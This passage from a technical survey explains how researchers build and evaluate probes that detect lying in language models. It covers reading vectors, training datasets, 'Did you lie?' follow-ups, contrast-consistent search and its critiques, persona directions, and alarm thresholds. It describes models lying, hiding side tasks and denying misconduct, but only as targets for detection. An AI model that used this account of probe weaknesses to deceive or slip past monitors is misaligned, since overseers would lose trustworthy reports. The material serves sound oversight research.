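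Zou and colleagues' reading vector, from *Representation Engineering*, starts from pairs. For each pair, subtract one activation from the other to get a difference *dᵢ*. Flip the sign of every second difference, then take the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. Flipping the signs brings the average close to zero, so the method in effect finds

v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u·dᵢ)²

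Without the flips, ordinary principal component analysis would subtract the average difference between honesty and dishonesty, which is what the method is meant to find. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so researchers still need labels to decide which end means honest.

The three methods agree if the lies and the honest examples form two round clouds of the same size. They disagree when examples with the same label vary much more in some directions than in others. The difference of means ignores this variation, and logistic regression gives less weight to the directions where it is large. The reading vector can be pulled towards those directions, because the sum it maximises equals

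N × [(u·m)² + the variance of u·dᵢ]

where *m* is the average difference before any flips. If the pairs differ by very different amounts along some direction, the second term can outweigh the first.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the first for whether the statement is false and the second for whether someone told the model to lie. In the training data, every lie follows an instruction to lie, and the lies average (1, 2). The honest answers follow no such instruction and average (0, 0). The difference of means is therefore (1, 2), and the probe's score is the first coordinate plus twice the second.

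| Case | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average lie in training | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Average honest answer in training | (0, 0) | 0 |
| New lie, told without an instruction | (1, 0) | 1 |
| New true answer, given despite an instruction to lie | (0, 2) | 4 |

If the training examples are close to their class averages, the probe separates them perfectly. But it ranks the new pair in the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 0. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the training averages, would pass the lie and flag the true answer. Held-out examples of the same kind as the training data would not reveal the problem, because the instruction and the lie still occur together in them.

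A different formula sometimes helps. Suppose the second coordinate varies within each group, with the training lies at (1, 1) and (1, 3) and the honest answers at (0, −1) and (0, 1). The averages are the same as before, so the difference of means is still (1, 2). Logistic regression without a penalty, run for long enough, approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which is (1, 0). The gap is 1 in that direction, compared with about 0.45 along (1, 2), and the resulting probe ranks the new pair correctly. The reading vector can do worse than the difference of means. If (1, 1) is paired with (0, 1), and (1, 3) with (0, −1), the differences are (1, 0) and (1, 4). Their first principal component points along roughly (1, 3.8), which is even closer to the instruction axis than (1, 2) is.

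Logistic regression succeeds here because the two groups overlap in the second coordinate (both contain an example at 1). If every lie follows one instruction and every honest answer follows another, it cannot separate lying from the instruction using the data alone. Adding the missing cases to the training set is a more reliable fix. With lies at (1, 2) and (1, 0) and honest answers at (0, 0) and (0, 2), the averages are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so even the difference of means gives (1, 0).

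### True statements and instruction pairs

The first training sets consisted of true and false statements, without instructions to lie. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on the activations that such statements produce, and Marks and Tegmark's datasets follow the same approach. A probe can learn about truth from these data, but they contain no examples of the model lying, because the model only reads the false statements.

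Instruction pairs introduce dishonesty through the prompt. The default pair, which Natarajan and colleagues took from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world" or "a deceptive person" doing the same. The response is the same, word for word, in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by the response's vocabulary, length or topic.

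With the ending removed, though, the training set contains no lies, because a fragment like "The blue whale is the" is neither true nor false. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probe learns the intent to deceive, citing as evidence that the wording of the instructions matters a lot and the choice of statements matters little. Their result would also fit a probe that detects only the instruction, like one that uses only the second axis in the two-dimensional example.

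Although the wording of instructions has a large effect on probes, more varied instructions don't automatically produce better ones, at least when the responses are still fragments of simple facts. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions. Some target particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and others express the basic contrast in different ways. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on these more varied sets and tested them on lies that a prompt had induced, median balanced accuracy across their models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

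### Role-play and broad mixtures

A probe can also be trained on whole conversations in which the model has a reason to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with simple role-playing scenarios as an alternative to instruction pairs. FIBS includes much longer scenarios. In one, the assistant works for a laboratory that grades used car batteries. The system prompt contains a test log showing a battery at 74% of its original capacity, but the assistant has already told a buyer several times that the figure is 92%. The buyer asks once more, and the label applies to the assistant's final reply.

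Hollinsworth and colleagues make these conversations by explicitly instructing a model to play a dishonest character, then deleting the instructions and keeping the conversation. When a model writes the next turn, its context contains only the facts and its own earlier lies, and it often continues to lie. The training set in the two-dimensional example lacked cases like these, where the model produces falsehoods without an instruction to lie in the prompt.

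FIBS combines 28 families of data, built in three main ways.

| Group | Families | Transcripts | How the examples are made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 19 | 124,224 | Take a conversation, often from an existing dataset such as MASK, and add a question and a reply |
| On-policy | 5 | 29,758 | Record turns from games, arguments with a pushy user, and conversations with dishonest characters |
| Bespoke | 4 | 9,034 | Build cases that the other groups lack, such as misreported tool results and questions about long passages |

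Here "on-policy" means that a model wrote many of the replies in response to the stored conversation. This was usually a different model from the one Hollinsworth and colleagues later probed.

Exactly half of the transcripts end in a falsehood. No family contributes more than 8,000 transcripts, so a single large source can't dominate. Hollinsworth and colleagues started with 455,899 candidates and kept the 208,145 where four inexpensive language models all agreed with the label. They then removed more transcripts to balance reply length and number of messages across the two labels. Otherwise, a probe might learn, for example, that lies tend to be longer.

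Much of the design breaks correlations between lying and the features that usually accompany it. In one family of examples, instructions to lie and instructions to be truthful each appear with both true and false answers. Another family comes from Among Us, a game in which hidden Impostors kill Crewmates and the players vote on whom to eject. Crewmates rarely lie, so a probe could get most of the labels right just by detecting the Impostor's role. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore had models replay some Crewmate turns with an added instruction to say something false, then removed that instruction from the stored transcript. In 39,250 of the follow-up examples, the reply is a stock phrase that appears under both labels. For example, "Yes, I was being straight with you" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so the probe has to use the context.

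FIBS still has gaps. One model, Gemma 3 27B, generated 47% of the replies, including those from a version modified not to refuse requests. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning, and most of the situations are artificial.

### Text that the probed model did not write

Both instruction pairs and FIBS rely mainly on off-policy text, which is easy to obtain but may not produce the activations that occur when a model generates a lie itself. Mixing sources can also create a shortcut, because if the model wrote all the lies and people wrote all the honest answers, a probe could learn to recognise the model's style instead of dishonesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues guard against this by including off-policy examples in the same families as their on-policy ones.

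The evidence on how much off-policy training reduces a probe's performance is indirect. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of responses that Gemma-2-9B had written. Their default probe, trained on off-policy fragments, had an average AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the labels, but the default probe did not use much of it. The probes trained on each dataset were also trained on the same scenarios as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from using off-policy text.

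Cooney and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem, because their on-policy probe also read a different kind of token from the off-policy instruction-pair probe. The on-policy probe did better on lies instilled by fine-tuning and slightly worse on prompted lies. Probes trained off-policy can still work on-policy. The FIBS probes detect misconduct in agents' own transcripts, and only two of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed wrote any of FIBS, Qwen3.5-122B (3%) and Nemotron-3 Super (0.7%).

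### Asking the model whether it lied

A lie can occur anywhere in a long response, and some misconduct involves no statement, as when an agent secretly copies a password file. Researchers can handle both problems by adding a question such as "Did you lie?" and reading the activations at the answer. This gives the probe a fixed place to read, and an agent that copied the file and denies it would then be lying.

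Cooney and colleagues train their Did-You-Lie probe on a model's answers about whether it lied. They ask the model which country a famous city is in, with instructions to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. After their usual check that the model knows the correct country, they ask whether it lied in its last message and fit the probe to the activation at its "yes" or "no". Reasoning models may reason before answering, but the probe uses only the activation at the "yes" or "no".

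The most useful training examples are lies that the model then denies, because it gives the same "no" after an honest response and the probe has to find some other difference. When the model confesses, a probe can classify the example from the word "yes" alone, because Cooney and colleagues discard honest responses followed by a false confession, so every "yes" in the training set comes after a lie. The exact question made little difference. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.82 when they asked about lying, and 0.79 when they asked whether the model had been honest or whether its answer was truthful.

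Instead of waiting for the model's answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues supply both possible answers. They add "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript and run the model twice, once with the reply "Yes." and once with "No." If the earlier response was a lie, then "Yes." is false and "No." is true. If it was honest, the reverse holds. The contrast score subtracts one probe output from the other:

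contrast = p(lie | "Yes.") − p(lie | "No.")

Subtracting the probe's score for "No." from its score for "Yes." removes whatever the context adds to both. Suppose that after a lie about the weather the probe gives 0.6 for "Yes." and 0.2 for "No." After an honest conversation about fraud it gives 0.7 and 0.9, because the topic raises both scores. The "Yes." scores alone make the honest conversation look more suspicious, but the contrast scores correctly rank the lie higher, at 0.4 against −0.2. For a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", a guilty model would lie by answering "No.", so the contrast score is the "No." score minus the "Yes." score.

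The question's wording matters more for small models when the method is used to monitor agents. A probe's AUROC varied across three questions by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion parameters or more. The best question was usually the one about "a hidden side task", which was exactly what the experimenters had planted. Someone monitoring a real agent wouldn't know so precisely what to ask about.

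A follow-up question can also be used without a probe. The self-report baseline is the log-probability that the model assigns to the admission minus the log-probability it assigns to the denial. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 2% after one response and 0.1% after another, and "Yes" the rest. It would almost always claim to have been truthful, but the scores are about −3.9 and −6.9, so the first response ranks as more suspicious. This method needs no training and no access to activations. It is also a strong baseline. On the eight models with hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most elaborate probe.

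Cooney and colleagues also test a trained version of this idea, based on earlier work by Pacchiardi and colleagues. After a response, they ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and record how strongly it leans towards "yes" on each. They then use logistic regression on those 50 numbers to predict whether the response was a lie. When they replaced the numbers with activations from the same questions, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76, so access to the model's internals does not guarantee a better detector.

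### Reading many tokens and layers at once

A linear probe that reads one token at one layer can use only the information already present in that activation. Cooney and colleagues tuned such probes heavily, and their best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model. They suggest reading several layers at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare four designs that use the same six layers. The table gives each design's size for Qwen3.5-397B and its AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts after one pass through the training data.

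| Probe | What it reads | Trained parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The last token, one layer at a time | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| Small neural network | The last token, one layer at a time | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| Early-fusion covariance (EFC) | All tokens in the last question and reply, all six layers together | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | The same tokens and layers as EFC | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

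The small neural network replaces the weighted sum with two layers of weights, so it can learn that a feature matters only in combination with another. The EFC probe joins the six layers' activations at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then uses the average of these numbers over the tokens, along with their covariance, which measures whether two of them rise and fall together. Suppose one number is high when the model refers to its earlier answer and another is high when it expresses confidence. Their covariance depends on whether they are high on the same token, but their averages do not. The EFC probe ignores the order of the tokens.

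The axial probe is a small transformer that can use the order of the tokens. At each step, it first combines information from earlier tokens within each layer, then combines the layers at each token. With 100 tokens and six layers, these two stages take 63,600 comparisons, while comparing all 600 token-layer positions with each other would take 360,000.

The EFC probe has about half as many parameters as the small neural network but scores much higher, so reading more of the activations seems to help more than adding parameters. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the two single-token designs, because their figures are averages over six separate layers, which Hollinsworth and colleagues would combine before using the probe. The linear probe's loss also fell from 0.442 to 0.339 at the last increase in learning rate they tried, so testing higher rates would probably have narrowed the gap.

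The axial probe's extra complexity also makes it harder to use for steering, because unlike a linear probe, it has no single direction to add to the residual stream.

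## Finding a direction without labelled lies

The probes described so far learn from labels that people supply, so they may learn what people believe instead of what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a well-known set of true and false statements includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is a textbook simplification. If the set labels this claim true and the model has learned otherwise, a probe that tracks what textbooks say will match the label better than one that tracks the model's belief. On uncontroversial statements the two probes agree, so their scores don't distinguish them. Researchers can delete the doubtful statements, but that leaves only questions on which people already agree, and a lie detector would be most useful on disputed questions.

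Burns and colleagues also worried that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model people reward for convincing answers may learn to make errors those people can't spot. Labels from the same people would not expose either problem. They therefore based their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), on a property that truth has whatever anyone believes: a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

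### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both and store the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).
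5. Answer a question by averaging p⁺, the probability for the "Yes" text, with 1 − p⁻, where p⁻ is the probability for the "No" text. Above 0.5, the answer is "yes".

The fit in step 4 uses no labels. It minimises the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by being small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The second term isn't enough on its own, because a probe could minimise it by classifying every text as false.

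Suppose activations have a single coordinate. The word "Yes" adds 5 to it and "No" subtracts 5, while a true answer adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. Two questions give four texts:

| Text | True? | Activation | After subtracting the average | p with w = 2, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | yes | 6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Are cats mammals? No | no | −6 | −1 | 0.12 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | no | 4 | −1 | 0.12 |
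| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | yes | −4 | 1 | 0.88 |

On the original activations, a probe could reach a loss near 0 by giving every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0, but it would then pick "yes" as the answer to every question. The average activation is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's average from its activations removes the effect of the word and leaves only the effect of truth. The probe in the table then has a consistency term of 0 and a confidence term of about 0.014. Giving both texts a probability of 0.5 would produce a total loss of 0.25, and giving both 0.9 would produce 1.45.

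With w = −2 the loss is the same, but the true texts get 0.12 and the false ones 0.88. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate, so a CCS probe's reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They also described a way to identify the false side without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true must also be false. The side where the probe puts that claim is the false side.

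### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7% on the same activations, so CCS recovered only part of the available information. CCS did worst on GPT-J, at 61.7%. GPT-J was the only one of the six models that processes text strictly from left to right, as today's chat models do.

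Accuracy varied less across prompts for CCS than for the outputs, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 6.1 percentage points respectively. Probes also transferred between tasks, and those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. This transfer makes it unlikely that each probe had learned only a quirk of its own dataset.

The evidence about false outputs was weaker. Wrongly answered questions in the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy but not the probe's. But Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate mistakes. They did not test a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time. They also warned that CCS can work only if the model is actively evaluating whether its input is true.

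### Other features satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let *g* be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. Now take a probe with p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. Its loss is

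[g − (1 − (1 − g))]² + min(g, 1 − g)² = 0 + 0

That is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's "answer" to every question is whether its number of words is even.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result for probabilities in between. They showed that, with a correction to the loss, any trained probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. On each question whose answer is to be reversed, the new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value, so a pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it is low when a probability is near 0 and not when one is near 1. The correction removes this bias by including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the minimum, which gives 0.01 in both cases.

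The proofs don't settle what CCS finds in practice, because a linear probe can use only what the activations contain, and training might still favour truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, using the same word in both texts of a pair. CCS classified the reviews well without the extra words, but its accuracy fell to 50% when they were added. Many but not all of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the added word perfectly. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations contained the right answer, but another feature was more prominent.

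Farquhar and colleagues then tried more natural distractions. They added to the prompt that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They admit that the probe may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the text. In another experiment, Alice correctly identified the topic of a passage unless it was a company, which she refused to identify because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well. This matters for lie detection because a model that can simulate Alice may represent her view in its activations alongside its own.

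Harmless changes in wording also affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt asked the model to interpret questions literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a detector of knowledge should not depend on such an instruction. However, the instruction may have made the model evaluate the answers more carefully, which Burns and colleagues had already named as a condition for CCS to work.

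The consistency requirement seems to have contributed little. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method without it, which finds the first principal component of the differences between the two normalised activations in each pair. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 percentage points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. Most of the accuracy of CCS therefore probably came from using paired texts.

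Instruction tuning made probes less sensitive to distracting features. A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to redirect probes on Chinchilla and on the base model T5-11B. On T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect was clear only after several repetitions, and the anti-capitalist Alice had little effect. Some CCS probes on this model still learned to predict "Banana" or "Shed". The result comes from a single 11-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence that the problem disappears in modern assistants.

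### Negation, and what would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained with and without labels on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA-30B and trained them on statements without negation about topics such as animals and cities. Depending on the layer, these probes classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes partly ignored the word "not". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

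CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann paired such statements with their negations. Its loss was low, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At one layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect negation despite the normalisation. This probe was a small neural network. A linear probe could hardly have separated the two groups this cleanly, because subtracting the averages in step 3 gives both groups the same mean *w·h + b* on the training data. But Levinstein and Herrmann also tried other designs, and accuracy was consistently close to chance.

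"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" argues that better normalisation would not fix the underlying problem. The probability that most people believe a statement and the probability that they don't add up to one, so a probe for popular opinion can be as coherent as a probe for truth. Requiring a probe to obey every law of probability would rule out some alternatives but leave many. The outputs of CCS also can't serve as the model's degrees of belief, because training pushes the probe towards certainty even when the model is unsure. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001.

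Levinstein and Herrmann use an example to show that accuracy isn't enough either to establish that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Suppose your uncle's predictions about share prices are always wrong. You can forecast prices perfectly by reversing his predictions. Your forecasts depend entirely on what he tells you, but they aren't his beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions. In the same way, a probe may extract something accurate from a model's activations that the model never uses. They draw on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to require that a representation of truth carry information about truth, affect what the model does, and be capable of being wrong.

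A sequel, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposes four criteria that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. CCS tests only one part of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. A model trained to predict text may track the truth because doing so improves its predictions, much as people can track some truths even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

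### Replies and repairs

Burns had anticipated part of the objection in a 2022 essay. He suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there may be far too many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Some later evidence supports them. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), linear classifiers on the activations of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B could predict both what a character in a story believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. The observer's beliefs were generally easier to predict, which is somewhat encouraging for Burns's proposal.

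Other researchers tried to stop the probe from picking up prominent features other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the usual normalisation removes only the difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, so the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. It therefore groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. If the prompts ending in "Banana" form one group and those ending in "Shed" another, this removes much of the difference between them. The method does not show whether a remaining feature belongs to the model or to a character it is simulating.

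*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) removes CCS's dependence on random starting weights by rewriting it as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation that gives the solution directly. The new versions performed about as well as the original. This makes the method more reliable, but a feature such as Alice's opinion can still satisfy the consistency requirement.

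CCS also requires someone to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), so it is not entirely "without supervision". Because it needs clear cases, the method suits questions with two opposed answers better than long replies that mix truth, omission and falsehood.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) applied the principal-component version of the approach outside lie detection, to judging which of two texts is better. On six datasets and four families of models, the probes agreed with human raters more closely than prompted answers did, with one exception. Probes trained on labels agreed with the raters more closely still.

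Most of the deception probes from 2025 and 2026 covered above use labels, though some methods still use paired texts, such as Hollinsworth and colleagues' contrast score. Labels have not solved the problem of simulated characters either. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing lie probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

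### Persona directions

If models represent the characters they play, researchers can also try to use those representations to find a direction for deception without labelling individual statements as lies. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, have a model play deceptive and honest characters and look for the difference in its activations. The method still depends on human judgement, because people decide which characters count as deceptive.

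For their deception direction, Mahadik and Skapars used eight deceptive roles, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact checker. Each character answered ten questions designed to tempt it to leave things out, under two versions of its instructions. For each character *p*, they averaged the activations at layer 14 over all the tokens of its responses to get a vector v_p. If D is the set of deceptive characters and H the set of honest ones, the direction is

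d = (1/|D|) Σ_{p in D} v_p − (1/|H|) Σ_{p in H} v_p

The direction *d* is a difference of means, as in ordinary probe training, but each data point is a character instead of a response. A new response gets the score *z*·*d*, where *z* is the response's average activation.

Mahadik and Skapars also computed the principal components of the character vectors, with the default assistant added as another character. Although this calculation doesn't use the division into deceptive and honest roles, the first component separated the two groups cleanly, with the default assistant close to the honest group. They then described each response by its position along the first three components and trained logistic regression on those three numbers. The hope is that a probe with so few inputs is less likely to learn the quirks of its training set.

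The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, then Llama-3-8B, with five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy. Sycophancy had its own direction, built in a similar way. Without any training on these datasets, the difference of means and the first component detected both behaviours to a useful degree. When the training and test data came from different datasets, the three-number probes beat full-activation probes in most cases, with the largest gains where the full-activation probes had transferred badly. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the three-number probes sometimes did worse, which would be expected if the discarded coordinates held clues specific to that dataset.

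Sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and using the persona components narrowed this gap. A direction built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

The test sets had only 40 to 201 responses for deception and 22 to 40 for sycophancy. With 20 lies and 20 honest responses, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so individual comparisons are much less reliable than the overall pattern.

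Mahadik and Skapars say their results need replication on larger models and other model families, and with more characters and questions. Adding characters did not steadily improve performance, and they do not know how best to choose them. It is also unclear how to build such a direction for an arbitrary behaviour, or whether the clusters reflect distinct states in the model or only how they built the directions. Scale has already proved a problem. When Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the deception direction for Llama-3.3-70B in *The Geometry of Lies*, it had an AUROC of only 0.148 on lies in which the model mostly denied knowing something it knew.

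## Scoring responses and setting an alarm threshold

A linear probe gives every token a score, but someone monitoring a model has to decide whether to raise an alarm about a whole response. To do that, they need a rule for combining the token scores into one response score and a threshold for that score. Both choices affect how many lies the probe catches and how many honest responses it flags, even though they don't change the probe's direction.

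### Combining the token scores

The usual rules score a response by the mean of its token scores, their maximum, or the score of its last token. A fourth rule uses the highest average over any run of, say, five consecutive tokens. The invented replies below are each 200 tokens long.

| Reply | Mean | Maximum | Last token | Highest five-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A five-token lie in the middle scores 0.9 per token, the rest 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
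| An honest reply about fraud scores 0.2 on every token | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| An honest reply has one odd token at 0.95, the rest at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The mean dilutes a short lie, so the honest reply about fraud scores higher than the lie. The maximum detects the lie but ranks the reply with one odd token above it. It also raises more false alarms on longer replies. If each token of an honest reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a 100-token reply raises a false alarm about 1% of the time and a 1,000-token reply nearly 10% of the time. The last token's activation can reflect the whole reply, but it may no longer encode an earlier lie. The five-token average ranks all three replies correctly, but only because the window happens to match the length of the lie.

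*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also describes a softmax rule, which gives high-scoring tokens more weight:

S = Σ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ)

When φ is large, the weights are nearly equal and S is close to the mean, while a small φ brings S close to the maximum. An attention probe learns from the training data how much to weight each token. Scoring every token before combining the scores also lets a reviewer see which words raised the overall score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the token scores as heat maps.

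Al Zami and colleagues compared several rules on Llama-3.3-70B, using the persona direction expanded with ten new roles. The table gives averages over five datasets from Liars' Bench. Recall here is the share of lies flagged at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat responses.

| Rule | AUROC, layer 20 | Recall, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 | Recall, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.887 | 18.7% | 0.899 | 41.3% |
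| Mean of the top 10% of tokens | 0.873 | 34.8% | 0.908 | 53.1% |
| Maximum | 0.858 | 33.6% | 0.910 | 54.8% |
| Last token | 0.843 | 31.2% | 0.880 | 42.2% |

At layer 20, the mean has the highest AUROC but catches the fewest lies, so a researcher who chose a rule by AUROC would pick the worst one for raising alarms. The maximum's advantage in recall is partly offset by more false alarms. At layer 40, the two rules' balanced accuracies imply that the maximum flagged about 5% of the honest answers in these datasets, compared with 2.5% for the mean.

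Other scoring rules did better in other experiments. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. But the researchers had fitted those directions at the last token, so the result mainly shows that a direction fitted at one position may not work at others. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. On familiar data, reading the last response token worked about as well as averaging, but averaging worked better on unfamiliar data.

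Matching the tokens used in training and testing doesn't remove the problem. A LessWrong post, *A deception probe result changed*, describes two probes for the small model Llama-3.2-3B, both trained on role-playing responses and tested on deliberately wrong answers. The probe that averaged the whole response had an AUROC of 0.221, and the one that averaged the last four tokens had 0.577. When the experimenter replaced each response with a fixed sentence stating the same answer, the whole-response probe's AUROC rose to 0.428 and the four-token probe's fell to 0.385. This is one person's experiment on one model, but it shows why a reported AUROC means little unless the researchers also report which tokens the probe used.

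### Setting the threshold on ordinary chat

Researchers usually set the threshold using responses unrelated to deception, often the model's responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They score each response and place the threshold so that 1% of the responses score above it, or 20 out of 2,000. This method needs no examples of lies, and it gives the operator a rough idea of how many alarms honest use will produce.

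The calibration responses must go through the same steps as the responses under test. For their Did-You-Lie probe, for instance, Cooney and colleagues asked "Did you lie?" after each Alpaca response before setting the threshold. A language model acting as a monitor also needs a threshold. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that a response was a lie, and counted ratings of 8 or more as alarms. They chose this threshold by judgement, without tuning it on data.

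Even if future traffic resembles the calibration set, the false positive rate (the share of honest responses flagged) will not be exactly 1%. With 2,000 calibration responses, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The rate varies much more with smaller sets. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calibrated a watermark detector to a 5% false positive rate on 20 random splits of its data. The rate on the remaining data ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%.

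A bigger problem is that the traffic may not resemble the calibration set. Honest answers about an illegal trade or a hazardous chemical may score higher than honest answers about recipes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch for a guardrail that compares texts instead of reading activations. At its threshold, the guardrail flagged none of the 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On legitimate requests with new wording and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

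Probes show the same problem. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds for six detectors on Alpaca and applied them to the honest answers in the five Liars' Bench datasets. The detectors flagged between 3% and 23% of these answers on average, instead of the intended 1%. The 23% came from a direction the researchers built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer.

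Setting a separate threshold on each dataset's own honest answers can help. For the widened persona direction, the shared Alpaca threshold caught 41% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest answers, while separate thresholds caught 47% and flagged 1%. Raising the threshold on a single dataset can never catch more lies, so the shared threshold must have been too low for some datasets and too high for others. But setting separate thresholds requires reliably labeled honest answers from each setting, which are hard to get for a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet.

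### The Apollo Research result

The most influential results in this field use the mean rule and an Alpaca threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research obtained them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two probes, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-playing scenarios. The probes read layer 22 of the model's 80, according to *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a LessWrong post that reuses their data.

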